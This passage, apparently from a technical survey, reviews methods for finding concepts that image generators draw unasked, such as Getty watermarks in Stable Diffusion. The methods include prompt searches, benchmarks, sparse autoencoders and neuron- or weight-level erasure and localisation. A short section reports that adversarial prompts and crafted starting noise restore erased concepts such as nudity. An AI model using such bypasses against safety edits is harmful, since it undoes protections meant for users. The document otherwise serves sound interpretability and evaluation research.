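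The researchers also looked at the cross-attention weights for the word "watermark". In their example, the last layer's weights were not concentrated on the visible watermark. We would expect this if the network had never learned to associate the word with the mark, but one example is weak evidence.

Their experiment with captions is more informative. They trained Stable Diffusion further on 160,000 pictures. Half were watermarked, and none of the captions contained the word "watermark". The share of generated images with an unrequested watermark rose to 30%. When they added the word to the captions of the watermarked pictures, the share was only 17%. Leaving the word out of the captions therefore seems to explain much of the problem, but not all of it.

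### Prompts that work without naming the watermark

Evidence from a lawsuit suggests that "watermark" was the wrong word to try. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, partly because the model drew Getty's watermarks. The High Court's 2025 judgment (copy at The National Archives) describes the tests Getty's side ran on several versions of the model. The testers used captions from Getty's website, reworded captions, and prompts they invented using the phrases "news photo" and "vector art".

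In versions 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, "news photo" prompts produced images with a Getty watermark, and a "vector art" prompt produced the watermark of iStock, Getty's sister brand. Ordinary users had also seen such watermarks, including one who typed "photo of two girls hugging" into version 2.1 and got a Getty watermark.

These prompts describe the kind of picture that usually carries a watermark without mentioning the watermark, and the network seems to have learned the mark as part of how such pictures look. So prompts could elicit watermarks in these versions after all. The case didn't cover version 1.5, which Liu and colleagues tested, but there's little reason to think it behaves very differently from these closely related versions.

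The expert witnesses explained that such prompts are hard to find because a watermark appears on thousands of pictures with different captions, so no single caption stands out as the one to try. If a model has memorised a whole picture, the obvious prompt is that picture's caption.

Later versions drew far fewer watermarks. Stable Diffusion XL and version 1.6, both from 2023, produced none in 2,600 attempts with prompts designed to elicit them. If those attempts are treated as independent, the true rate for such prompts is probably below about 0.12%. Getty's other experiments did produce a few watermarks, including on three images of a Brisbane stadium from version 1.6. One expert thought better filtering was a likely reason for the decline. The developers of version 1.2 had already filtered out training pictures that a classifier judged more than 50% likely to have a watermark, but that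 version still drew watermarks.

Both experts agreed that the tests prove watermarks can occur but can't be used to estimate how often. The testers chose prompts that were likely to produce watermarks, and an estimate for ordinary use would need many more images from a wide range of users' prompts. The court found Stability AI liable for limited trade mark infringement through versions 1.x and 2.x of Stable Diffusion, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Getty Images v Stability AI*.

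No one seems to have published a repeat of Liu and colleagues' correlation test on a model from 2025 or 2026, so we don't know whether current models still draw watermarks more readily unasked than on request.

### Refrigerators that are closed only by default

Some everyday properties behave like the watermark. *DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) compares what image models draw by default with what they draw when asked. Its benchmark covers 30 kinds of object and 494 attributes, such as colours and materials. Each plain prompt ("A table in a living room") has variants that add one attribute ("A metal table in a living room").

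For every image, a second model estimates the probability that the picture shows, say, a metal table. The score for attribute $a$ under prompt $p$ compares it with the other attributes of the same type:

$$S(p,a) = \text{mean probability of } a \;-\; \text{mean probability of the alternatives}$$

If a set of images averages 0.7 for "closed refrigerator" and 0.2 for "open refrigerator", then "closed" scores 0.5, the difference between the two. The score measures what the model draws by default when the prompt doesn't mention the attribute, and how well the model follows the prompt when it does.

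Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew refrigerators in few colours by default but produced different colours when asked. The opposite happened with closed refrigerators, which models drew from plain prompts but rarely on request. Captions may be the cause here too. People seldom write that a refrigerator is closed, so a caption that mentions the door may usually accompany a picture of an open one.

The larger models in the study, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev, followed requests better than the smaller ones but showed less variety by default, so their default images are an especially poor guide to what they can do. Teotia and colleagues also tested an in-house model whose training data they knew, and found a correlation of 0.85 between the variety in its training images and that in its default images.

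### Comparing generated images with real ones

Both studies so far start from a list of concepts. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Bohacek, Fel and colleagues, 2025) instead aims to find gaps that nobody had thought to look for. The researchers took 10,000 captioned pictures from LAION-5B, a web collection used to train many image models. They then generated a picture from every caption with each of four models (Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky), producing matched sets of real and generated images.

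To compare the sets, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the activations of DINOv2, a vision model that learned from pictures without captions. The SAE learned 32,000 features from about 1.28 million photographs. In this type of SAE, each feature's direction must be a weighted average of activations from real pictures, which makes the features depend less on the random start of training. The researchers named the features they discuss by looking at the images that activated each one most.

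Let $\xi_k(x)$ be the activation of feature $k$ for a real picture $x$, and $\xi_k(x')$ its activation for a generated picture $x'$. The blindspot score is

$$\delta(k)=\sigma\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\xi_k(x')\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\xi_k(x)\big]\Big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The sigmoid $\sigma$ squeezes the difference between the two averages into a number from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 means that the feature is equally active in both sets. Below 0.1, Bohacek and colleagues call the concept suppressed, and above 0.9 exaggerated. Since $\sigma(2.2)$ is about 0.9, the cut-offs correspond to gaps of about -2.2 and +2.2. (The paper also gives a second formula for $\delta$, but its sign is reversed, so exaggerated concepts would come out as suppressed.)

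It is not entirely clear how the researchers applied the cut-offs. They mention a sigmoid temperature of 0.8, which by the usual convention would move the cut-offs to about ±1.8. It is even less clear how a rare concept could count as suppressed. Activations in this SAE can't be negative, so the gap can reach -2.2 only if a feature averages at least 2.2 across all the real pictures. A feature that is active in one picture in a hundred would need an activation of at least 220 in that picture, but Bohacek and colleagues describe values of only up to 10. They probably applied some further scaling step. The ranking of concepts is more reliable than the cut-offs, provided that any scaling was the same for every feature.

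The suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the blank white areas of documents. The exaggerated ones included palm trees, wood-grain backgrounds and heavy shadows under animals. All four models suppressed concepts more often than they exaggerated them.

The two versions of Stable Diffusion had very similar scores, with a correlation of 0.82 across the 32,000 features. Stable Diffusion 1.5's scores correlated much less with those of PixArt (0.41) and Kandinsky (0.46). For example, only Kandinsky tended to leave out pans. All four models learned from LAION-5B or collections derived from it, so the pool of training pictures can't fully explain these differences.

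Concepts that were less common in the real pictures tended to have larger gaps, so rarity seems to matter. In *FailureAtlas*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automatically searched for the smallest combinations of concepts that make a model fail. They found more than 247,000 groups of failures in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and similarly linked them to scarce training data. But some failures involve concepts that aren't especially rare, such as the beakers that Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues studied.

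### Why a missing concept may still be in the model

A low blindspot score describes the images a model produces. The 32,000 features are from DINOv2, and Bohacek and colleagues did not examine the internals of the image models. A concept could be rare in a model's images for several reasons unrelated to whether the model learned it.

A concept may be missing from a generated image because the caption didn't mention it. If a photo shows a ring on a wooden table and the caption mentions only the ring, an image of the ring on a plain background still matches the caption. The SAE could also be under-detecting a concept that is in the image. It learned its features from photographs, so it may respond more weakly to a generated bird feeder than to a real one, even when a person would recognise both.

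To guard against these possibilities, Bohacek and colleagues tested two blindspots directly. They had GPT-4o write 50 prompts that highlight a concept, generated five images from each prompt and checked every image by eye. Kandinsky generally failed to draw bird feeders, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 generally failed to draw glossy DVD discs. Parts of the object sometimes appeared, such as the string of a feeder or the hole in a disc. The result is more convincing because each model could draw the object that the other generally failed to draw, which shows that the prompts and the checking procedure worked.

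For these two concepts, 50 sensible prompts didn't reliably work. Kandinsky may never have learned to draw bird feeders, or it may have a hidden capability that the prompts don't elicit, like the women with hats in Park and colleagues' experiment. We can't tell which from the images, because they can't prove that a model is unable to draw something, though a single clear example is enough to prove that it can.

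The score can also miss implicit concepts. Suppose watermarks appear in 11% of the real pictures and 11% of the generated ones, with equal strength. The gap is zero and the score is 0.5, so the audit does not flag the watermarks, even though nobody asked for them in the generated pictures.

### Comparing one model with another

Another way to find unrequested concepts is to give two models the same prompts and look for differences. *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models* (Dunlap, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) introduces CompCon, which automates this comparison.

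CompCon first shows GPT-4o the two models' images for the same prompt, one model per row, and asks which attributes appear more in the top row. It then checks each suggested attribute on a larger set of images with CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. A prompt counts as diverging if the attribute matches the first model's images well enough and the second model's images clearly less well.

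Next, CompCon looks for the kind of prompt that causes the difference. GPT-4o compares diverging prompts with the others and describes what the diverging ones have in common. It then writes 25 new prompts that fit the description without mentioning the attribute. Both models generate images from these prompts, CLIP scores the images, and the results feed into the next round.

In one comparison, prompts about strong emotions led PixArt to add flames, while SDXL-Lightning, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL, did not. Prompts about sadness or empty cities led PixArt to draw wet streets. The share of generated prompts that produced that difference rose from 8% in the first round to 52% in the last.

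Dunlap and colleagues also built a test with 60 known differences, each made by adding an attribute to one of two identical prompts. CompCon's top suggestion scored 0.60 out of 1 for naming the attribute, compared with 0.47 for the best alternative. When the researchers inserted random attributes that weren't there, these scored at most 1% on the divergence measure, compared with 15% for real ones. So most differences CompCon confirms are probably real, but it misses or misnames many.

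Flames and wet streets are implicit concepts in the same sense as the watermark, but prompts can elicit them, since any of these models can presumably draw flames on request. A difference between two models can also arise because the second fails to draw what the prompt implies. SDXL-Lightning drew fewer signs of decay than PixArt even for prompts about abandoned places, which imply decay. Comparing two models won't reveal anything that both add equally often.

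### Letting a program look for the prompt

The strongest way to challenge a claim that no prompt can elicit a concept is to search automatically, because a program can try thousands of prompts, including combinations that no person would think of.

Zheng and Fang (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, present a search method called EmbGA, which they designed to describe what a set of images shows beyond the prompt. It starts from a plain prompt $x$ and a set of images $I$, and looks for a string of tokens $c$ that makes the prompt fit the images better:

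$$c^{*}=\arg\max_{c}\;\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\cos\big(f_{\text{text}}(x,c),\,f_{\text{img}}(i)\big)$$

Here $f_{\text{text}}$ and $f_{\text{img}}$ are CLIP's encoders for text and images, and the cosine is higher when the two match. To search the possible strings, EmbGA uses a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates over many generations:

1. It fills the population with random strings, ten tokens long in the main test, and scores each one.
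2. It picks parents by drawing three candidates at random and keeping the best.
3. It turns the parents' tokens into vectors and mixes them position by position. If the parents have vectors $p_0$ and $p_1$ at some position, the offspring gets $r\,p_0+(1-r)\,p_1$, with $r$ drawn at random between 0 and 1.
4. At about one position in ten, it moves the result part of the way towards the vector of a random token.
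5. It replaces every vector with the nearest real token, so that each candidate is text again, and scores the new strings.
6. Each offspring competes with the parent it most resembles and takes its place only if it scores higher. This stops one family of similar strings from taking over.

Mixing vectors allows smaller changes than swapping whole tokens, and a single swap can destroy a good candidate. The search needs only pictures from the image model, so it also works on commercial systems.

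Zheng and Fang tested EmbGA on six cases. In one, the plain prompt was "President is writing a speech for the nation" and the hidden concept was a bald president with a red tie. With 4,000 candidates, EmbGA matched the images better on average than six other search methods. It took about eight minutes per run, while the two that rely on a language model took more than four hours and more than seven hours.

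The strings themselves were much less impressive. A language model gave each token 1 point if it named the hidden concept, 0.5 if it hinted at it and 0 if it was unrelated. EmbGA averaged 0.088 per token, or less than one point for a string of ten. The language-model methods averaged 0.077 with only 100 candidates each, while EmbGA averaged 0.034 when limited to the same number. EmbGA's best case, an elderly diner, scored 0.209, or about two points out of ten, so even there an auditor would have to pick a few useful words out of mostly irrelevant ones. Zheng and Fang advise treating the strings as candidate descriptions.

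The test images also limit what the results show about concepts that prompts can't elicit. Zheng and Fang had a language model combine each plain prompt with its hidden concept, then gave the resulting prompts to Midjourney, a commercial image generator. The president has a red tie because the prompt included one. EmbGA recovered part of a description that the researchers had withheld from it, but Midjourney can draw those concepts when prompted.

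EmbGA also never generates images from its strings, so a high score shows only a match according to CLIP. To test whether any prompt elicits a watermark, a search would have to generate images from each candidate prompt and check them with a watermark detector. CompCon's second stage already works much like this, with CLIP as the detector. One could run that stage on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and XL, which differ greatly in how often they draw Getty's watermark, and see whether it finds "news photo" and "vector art" on its own.

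Such a search would be slow. CompCon takes about five minutes for a round of 25 prompts, with three images per prompt from each of two models. At that pace, generating three images for each of EmbGA's 4,000 candidates would take nearly seven hours per generation. Three images are also too few to notice a weak effect. If a prompt produces a watermark in one image out of a hundred, three images would include no watermark 97% of the time, so the search would usually discard the prompt.

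## Searching neuron by neuron

Researchers who have a model's weights can search the network for the parts that produce a concept instead of searching for a prompt. They usually compare the network's activity with and without the concept, then ablate the neurons or weights most associated with the difference.

A neuron-by-neuron search first has to make the concept present. A prompt-led search uses prompts that name the concept, so it can't find a concept that no prompt evokes. An image-led search uses pictures of the concept, which can come from anywhere, including images the model produced without being asked for the concept. Most of the methods below are prompt-led.

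### Prompts with and without the concept

In *ConceptPrune*, Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2025) removed concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.5 by setting selected weights to zero, without retraining. They searched the network's 16 feed-forward layers, which process each position in the image separately. Each layer has two weight matrices. The first produces a list of activations, and the second, $W$, combines them into the layer's output. They searched only $W$, which gave the best results in their tests, and selected individual weights, although the paper calls them neurons.

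The researchers write pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" and "a cat". For styles they use 20 different objects. The model runs on both prompts of a pair from the same starting noise, and every weight gets a score for each set of prompts:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\;\|H_j\|_2$$

Here $H_j$ contains the values of activation $j$ across all prompts in the set and all image positions, and the norm $\|H_j\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. A weight scores high if it is large and multiplies a strong activation.

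In each row of the matrix, the search selects the weights whose scores with the target prompts are in the top $k$% (2% for styles and objects, 1% for nudity), then excludes any that score at least as high with the reference prompts. It repeats this separately at each of the first 10 of 50 generation steps (9 for nudity), and a weight selected at any of these steps becomes zero permanently.

An invented row with three weights shows how the two tests work together.

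| | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | -2 | 1 |
| Activation norm, target prompts | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Score, target prompts | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Activation norm, reference prompts | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Score, reference prompts | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If the rule keeps one weight per row, it keeps the third, whose score of 3 also exceeds its reference score of 1. A rule that allowed more weights per row would still select only the third, because the other two score the same with and without the concept.

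This procedure removed about 0.12% of the model's weights. On a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, the number that led to nudity fell from 796 to 47. After the procedure removed one of ten object classes, such as parachutes or churches, a classifier still recognised the object in 1.7% of images on average. In a few examples, Chavhan and colleagues also zeroed the weights that respond more to the reference prompts. The object then disappeared while the style remained, which suggests the search separates the two.

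Removing artistic styles also worsened image quality, raising FID, a standard measure of how far generated images are from real ones, from 14.5 to 16.9. Removing the English springer, a breed of dog, removed some related breeds too. The researchers expect image quality to suffer if they remove very many objects at once.

ConceptPrune did worse when Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024) tested it on the same ten classes in Stable Diffusion 1.4 for *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*. The classifier still recognised the removed object in 13% of images on average, and in 37% for gas pumps. Accuracy on the other classes fell from 78% to 66%. Chavhan and colleagues had reported 86% after pruning, which is higher than the 78% Nguyen and colleagues measured before pruning. The two tests evidently differed, so it's hard to say how much ConceptPrune reduces accuracy on the other classes.

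Suppose someone uses ConceptPrune to look for watermarks by comparing "a kitten on a blanket, watermark" with "a kitten on a blanket". In Stable Diffusion 1.5, adding the word doesn't make watermarks more common, but it still changes the prompt embedding, which raises some activations and lowers others. Many of the top 2% of weights would pass the comparison for this reason alone. The search would therefore return weights that respond to the word "watermark" but might have nothing to do with watermarks in images.

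A prompt that elicits the concept indirectly partly solves the problem. "News photo" produced Getty watermarks in several early versions of Stable Diffusion, so one could compare "news photo of a stadium" with "photo of a stadium". But the selected weights would then cover everything that distinguishes news photos from other photos, not just the watermark.

### Newer prompt-led searches

Deng, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Forget-It-All*, address two weaknesses of this approach. One is that a weight can look important because of a chance difference between two runs. They therefore generate several images from prompts such as "a golf ball on the table" and "a table", and score each weight by

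$$\max(0,\;\mu_c-\mu_b-\sigma_b)$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\mu_b$ are its average responses with and without the concept, and $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation without it. If a weight averages 2.0 without the concept, with a standard deviation of 0.5, an average of 2.3 with the concept scores zero and an average of 3.0 scores 0.5.

The test is stricter with more images, and the paper gives their number as 50 in one place and 10 in another. With 10 independent images per prompt, a weight that doesn't respond to the concept would still pass at a given step about one time in 40. With 50, it would almost never pass. The method then combines the scores from all generation steps and favours weights that respond both strongly and often, which should filter out some of those that passed by chance.

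The other weakness appears when several concepts have to be removed from a model at once. ConceptPrune zeroes every weight on any concept's list. Deng and colleagues noticed that a small group of weights responded to most or all of the concepts they wanted to remove. Their method leaves these weights unchanged because they probably do something generally useful.

When they removed ten classes at once by zeroing under 0.3% of the weights, the classifier recognised the objects in 1.9% of images, compared with 7.3% for ConceptPrune and 90.3% for the unedited model. The two methods differed more in how well they preserved other classes. When five classes were removed, accuracy on the other five was 77% with the new method and 52% with ConceptPrune. The two methods also score weights differently, so protecting the shared weights may explain only part of the gain.

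Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, work with much larger units. Each of their "unit neurons" is a whole linear module, in practice an entire weight matrix. They select modules by comparing each one's responses to a prompt describing the concept and to an empty prompt over the course of generation, then retrain the selected modules instead of zeroing them. They also describe NeurErase, a method that switches off neurons in the cross-attention value layers during early generation steps.

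These refinements make the selection more careful, but it still depends on a prompt that elicits the concept. If the images made with the concept prompt contain no more watermarks than the others, extra samples only give a more precise measurement of how the network responds to the word.

### Single neurons for single images

Some captions make Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduce a training image almost exactly, whatever the starting noise. In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons responsible. A neuron here is one output of a cross-attention value layer (the part that computes $V$). Their search started from 500 captions known to cause copying, so it too depends on prompts.

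NeMo tests for copying by subtracting the starting noise from the network's first noise estimate and comparing the results across several random seeds. The results differ for an ordinary caption but are much alike for a memorised one. The test is quick because it needs only one step per seed, not whole generated images.

NeMo then looks for neurons with unusual activations. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ for the memorised caption, and a mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ over ordinary captions, its score is

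$$z_i=\frac{a_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

The method switches off all neurons that score above 5 or below -5. If the results across seeds are still too similar, it lowers the threshold in steps of 0.25 and adds the most active neurons in each layer, until the similarity drops to a level typical of ordinary captions. Finally, it switches neurons back on, first one layer at a time and then one by one, and drops from the list any that can be switched back on without restoring the copying.

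For images that the model copied exactly, this last stage cut the median number of neurons from 26.5 to 4. For 28 captions, one neuron was enough. Two neurons in the first value layer together accounted for 17% of the exact copies. One was associated with pictures of people and the other with podcast covers.

The controls make this result convincing. Hintersdorf and colleagues measured similarity to the training image with a score that is 1 for identical pictures. It was 0.83 initially, 0.80 after they switched off random neurons from the same layers, and 0.09 after they switched off the selected ones. They used different seeds for the search and the test. Switching off as many as 750 of the selected neurons hardly affected image quality on ordinary prompts. They also ran NeMo on 500 captions that the model had not memorised, and it found no neurons for most of them.

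But Hintersdorf and colleagues suggested that the neurons trigger the copying and other parts of the network carry it out, so the neurons may not contain the image. *Finding Dori*, a follow-up by Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), supports this. After NeMo's pruning, the original captions reproduced only 20% of the images, but specially tuned prompt embeddings reproduced 99%.

The researchers tuned these embeddings on the images they wanted to recover, so the embeddings might have supplied the content. To check, they applied the same amount of tuning to images that the model had not memorised. This almost never reproduced the images, and doing so reliably took more than ten times as many tuning steps. Most of the content must therefore have come from the model.

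Kowalczuk and colleagues also found many different embeddings that produced the same image. The activations from these embeddings differed about as much as the activations for different memorised images, and a search selected different neurons or weights depending on the embedding. So a prompt-led search may find the connection between one prompt and an image, but leave the image itself in the model.

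The same could be true of ConceptPrune. In Chavhan and colleagues' own tests, an automated attack that altered the prompts got the pruned model to produce nudity 64.8% of the time. By changing only the starting noise, Li and colleagues brought back concepts that eight other methods had been used to remove. However, they built that noise from a picture of the concept, so some of the content may have come from the picture.

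Pruning a model to suppress a memorised image creates a small-scale version of the hidden-concept problem, because the image's caption no longer produces it but an internal change still does. Such models would be useful for testing new search methods, since researchers would know what was hidden. The test would be imperfect because one fixed image is simpler than a concept that can appear in many forms.

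### Starting from pictures

*Cones* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) starts from three to five photographs of a subject, such as a particular cat, and pairs them with a prompt like "a V* cat", where V* is a placeholder with no useful meaning to the model. The method searches weights in the attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the paper again calls single weights neurons.

Let $L$ be the training loss on the photographs, plus a second term that keeps the model able to draw other cats. A weight $\theta$ qualifies if

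$$\theta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} > 0$$

This condition means that moving the weight slightly towards zero lowers the loss, so the model gets slightly better at drawing this cat. For example, if the weight is -0.5 and the gradient is -2, their product is 1, and moving the weight 1% closer to zero lowers the loss by about 0.01.

A small improvement doesn't guarantee that zeroing the weight will help, so the method samples the gradient at several points on the way to zero. In practice, it gives every weight a multiplier that starts at 1, trains the multipliers for 1,000 steps, and zeroes the weights whose multipliers have fallen far enough. For one subject, it zeroed about 1.3% of the weights in the searched layers.

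After this, the prompt "a V* cat" produces the cat in the photographs. Zeroing weights here makes a concept appear, whereas ConceptPrune uses it to remove one. The images were about as similar to the photographs (0.725 on a similarity score) as those from DreamBooth, which retrains all the weights (0.731). Zeroing the weights for both a cat and a wooden pot produced the two in the same picture.

There are good reasons to doubt that the cat was already in the network, hidden by the weights that were zeroed. The model had probably never learned about this particular cat, and Liu and colleagues themselves write of implanting the subject. The 1,000 steps are effectively training, except that each weight must end up either unchanged or at zero.

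The choice of which weights to zero can also carry a lot of information. For one subject, the list takes up 1.43 megabytes, enough to hold several small compressed photographs. The steering vectors that Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues fitted to example pictures have the same problem.

Liu and colleagues found that zeroing the weights worked about as well as retraining them with full precision, which is some evidence that the weights are special. This shows that zeroing is an effective way to adjust those weights, but it is weak evidence about what the network contained beforehand.

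As with steering vectors, one could find out by comparing small models trained with and without the object. For an object as familiar as a cat, the most likely explanation is that the model can already draw cats and zeroing the weights adds what is distinctive about this one.

### Weights that help and weights that hinder

Nguyen and colleagues' own method, component attribution, can look for weights of both kinds. Let $J$ be a measure of how well the model generates a concept. The effect of a single weight $w_i$ is approximately

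$$J(w)-J(w\text{ with }w_i=0)\;\approx\;w_i\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i}$$

A positive value means that the weight contributes to the concept, so zeroing it should make the concept rarer. If the value is negative, the weight suppresses the concept. For example, with a slope of 3, zeroing a weight of 0.2 should lower $J$ by 0.6, and zeroing a weight of -0.2 should raise $J$ by 0.6.

The approximation gives the scores for all the weights at once, without zeroing each in turn. Nguyen and colleagues checked it by zeroing small random sets of weights 1,000 times, and the predicted changes matched the real ones well. This check is weaker for the weights with the most extreme scores, because random sets contain few of them.

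To erase a concept, they compare the network's noise estimates for the concept's name with those for an empty prompt, so this search also depends on a prompt. After they zeroed about 0.1% of the weights, the removed objects were recognisable in 1.8% of images. Average accuracy on the other classes fell from 78% to 71%, a smaller loss than when they ran ConceptPrune.

To amplify a concept, they use the training loss on five pictures together with the concept's name, and now remove the weights with the most negative scores. When asked for a cassette player, Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew a recognisable one in 7.2% of images before the removal and 27.6% after it. The rate for chain saws rose from 69% to 98%, while the rates for the other classes fell by between 0.4 and 4 percentage points.

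This is the best evidence so far that zeroing weights can make an existing concept easier to elicit, since the model could already draw all these objects some of the time. However, the five pictures were ones the classifier had recognised correctly, and the same classifier scored the results. Some of the gain may be a shift towards pictures that this classifier recognises most easily.

Nguyen and colleagues distinguish their method from Cones, which they describe as inserting new objects, but the two selection rules are nearly identical. For amplification, $J$ is minus the training loss $L$, so a weight with a negative $w_i\,\partial J/\partial w_i$ has a positive $w_i\,\partial L/\partial w_i$, which is the Cones condition. The rule therefore can't be used to determine whether the model already had a concept. The 7.2% shows that it did for cassette players, and watermarks that it draws when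 the prompt doesn't ask for them would show the same for watermarks.

### Shared neurons and polysemantic neurons

One objection to all these searches is that neurons are polysemantic, so removing one concept must damage others. Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) raise it in *Concept Acupuncturist* and use sparse autoencoders instead. In a preliminary study, they observe that existing removal methods often suppress the target concept but reduce image quality, and they conclude that searching by neuron is too coarse.

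The evidence is indirect because it comes from measuring images, not what individual neurons respond to. Some of the methods discussed retrain large parts of the model rather than selecting neurons. Zeroing weights could also lower image quality by disturbing later layers, even if each weight had only one role.

Other results do show that concepts share weights. English springers share some weights with other dogs, and Nguyen and colleagues found that removing Rembrandt's style could affect Caravaggio's. But these pairs look alike, so representing them separately would be wasteful. The weights that Deng and colleagues found for nearly every concept probably handle something general, like edges or texture. None of these cases demonstrates polysemanticity in the strict sense, which means responding to *unrelated* things.

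Deng and colleagues provide a better hint by using ConceptPrune to remove five classes at once. After they removed garbage trucks, cassette players, springers, chain saws and tench (a fish), French horns were recognisable in 84% of images but gas pumps in only 22.5%. It isn't obvious what gas pumps have in common with the removed classes, except perhaps that some of them are also boxy machines.

In one layer, the Cones weights for the cat and the wooden pot overlapped by 2.42%, so the two subjects used mostly different weights. But if each set made up about 1.3% of that layer, as the sets did on average, two random sets would overlap by about 0.7%. The subjects therefore shared more than three times as many weights as expected by chance.

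Polysemanticity is a property of activations, but ConceptPrune, *Forget-It-All*, Cones and component attribution all select single weights. Some of a polysemantic neuron's many weights may matter for only one of its concepts, so weight searches could in principle avoid some of the problem. Of the methods tested in detail here, only NeMo selects neurons in the usual sense, and it caused little measurable damage to ordinary images.

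When concepts share neurons, a search seems to be less precise at isolating one of them, but still useful. Removing the neurons for watermarks, for example, could also make the model worse at drawing the lettering on signs and book covers.

### What a localisation claim has to rule out

If zeroing some neurons makes watermarks rarer, it doesn't follow that those neurons produce watermarks. The change might also come from general damage or from chance. Several controls would help to exclude such explanations:

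- Zero the same number of random neurons in the same layers. If that also reduces watermarks, the selected neurons aren't special. For single weights, the random set should have similar sizes too, since removing large weights does more damage.
- Test on new seeds and new prompts. A search over millions of weights can easily find some that happen to matter for the images used in the search.
- Measure unrelated concepts one at a time, along with close relatives of the target. An average over ordinary prompts could hide a loss as large as the one for gas pumps.
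- Run the search on two sets of images or prompts that don't differ in the concept. NeMo mostly returned nothing in this situation, but a rule that always takes the top 2% may return a long list.
- Try to bring the concept back by another route. Kowalczuk and colleagues' results show that a concept can vanish for one prompt and remain available to other inputs.

### Comparing images made from the same prompt

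The searches differ in whether they could even begin with a watermark that no prompt elicits.

| Search | What it starts from | Could it start from watermarked images alone? |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptPrune and *Forget-It-All* | Prompts with and without the concept's name | No |
| NeMo | Captions that reproduce training images | No |
| Component attribution, to erase | The concept's name and an empty prompt | No |
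| Component attribution, to amplify | Five pictures and the concept's name | Yes, if a neutral caption replaced the name |
| Cones | Three to five pictures and a placeholder | Yes, but it might implant the watermark |

The same prompt sometimes produces an implicit concept and sometimes doesn't. This variation is the most natural source of evidence about the concept, but none of these methods uses it. The search proposed below would use it.

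The first step is to generate many images from each of a set of ordinary captions, using different starting noise. A detector then sorts the images into those with a watermark and those without. Each neuron's score is the difference between its average activation in the two groups, computed caption by caption and divided by the neuron's standard deviation. Because each comparison uses images generated from the same caption, the difference can't be a response to the word "watermark" or to any other word.

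A detector flagged about 11% of Stable Diffusion 1.5's images as watermarked, so 1,000 images would give roughly 110 flagged and 890 unflagged. Chance alone would then move a neuron's score by about 0.1. Among 10,000 neurons, some would score much higher by chance, so a cautious threshold would be about 0.46. If a third of the flagged images were actually clean, every real difference would shrink by about a third and be harder to see.

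The timing of the measurement also matters because, from the second step on, the network receives a partly denoised image. Once a watermark has begun to form in that image, some neurons will respond to it without having helped create it. Early steps are therefore more informative, although their signal may be weaker. Some neurons will also respond to features that often accompany watermarks, such as the plain backgrounds of stock photographs.

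Only an intervention can tell these apart. The researchers would generate images from new seeds with the selected neurons on and then off, using the same starting noise for both, and count the watermarks. About 400 images per condition would usually be enough to detect a drop in the true rate from 11% to half that, and pairing the images by starting noise might reduce the number needed. They would also set the neurons to the values they had in the watermarked images. If watermarks then became much more common, setting the neurons would be a way to elicit a concept that the word doesn't elicit.

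This last test would avoid the main weakness of Cones. It doesn't train the network or fit a vector to outside pictures, so if the watermarks appeared, the model must already have been able to draw them. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the watermark might depend on a combination of neurons and so be missed when they are tested one at a time.

The design still depends on a detector, and a detector exists only for concepts that someone has already noticed.

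## Searching for features without naming the concept first

Neuron searches start from something that already picks out the concept, such as a prompt or a set of pictures. Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require this. Researchers record an image model's activations as it generates many thousands of ordinary pictures, train the SAE to rebuild those activations from a few features at a time, and then look at what each feature responds to. If many of the pictures contain watermarks, one feature may represent watermarks even though nobody was looking for them.

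The difficulty comes afterwards. A dictionary has thousands of features, and most researchers end up using words to find the one they want.

### Training a dictionary on SDXL Turbo

In *One-Step is Enough* (2024), Surkov, Wendler and colleagues trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL that needs one to four denoising steps. The prompt enters its U-Net through 11 transformer blocks. They switched off each block in turn and selected four that had a large effect on the picture: one in the half that shrinks the grid, one at the bottleneck and two in the half that expands it.

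Each SAE learns from one block's update, which is what the block adds to the activations passing through it at position $(i,j)$:

$$\Delta D_{ij} = D^{\text{out}}_{ij} - D^{\text{in}}_{ij}$$

To produce the training data, the model generated 1.5 million one-step images from captions in the LAION-COCO collection. Each image has 16 × 16 positions, so each SAE was trained on 384 million updates. Each update is a list of 1,280 numbers, and the SAE receives only these numbers, not the captions.

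The encoder turns an update into 5,120 coefficients, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. This rule replaces the penalty on the size of the code in simpler SAEs. In the best version $k$ was 160, so the SAE describes every position as a sum of at most 160 directions:

$$\Delta D_{ij} \approx \sum_{\rho} S^{\rho}_{ij}\, f_\rho$$

where $f_\rho$ is the direction of feature $\rho$ and $S^\rho_{ij}$ its strength at that position.

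To find out what a feature responds to, the researchers average its strength over all positions in each image and look at the images with the highest averages. A heat map of $S^\rho_{ij}$ then shows which part of the picture activates it. To find out what it does, they change it while the model draws:

$$\Delta D'_{ij} = \Delta D_{ij} + A_{ij}\, f_\rho$$

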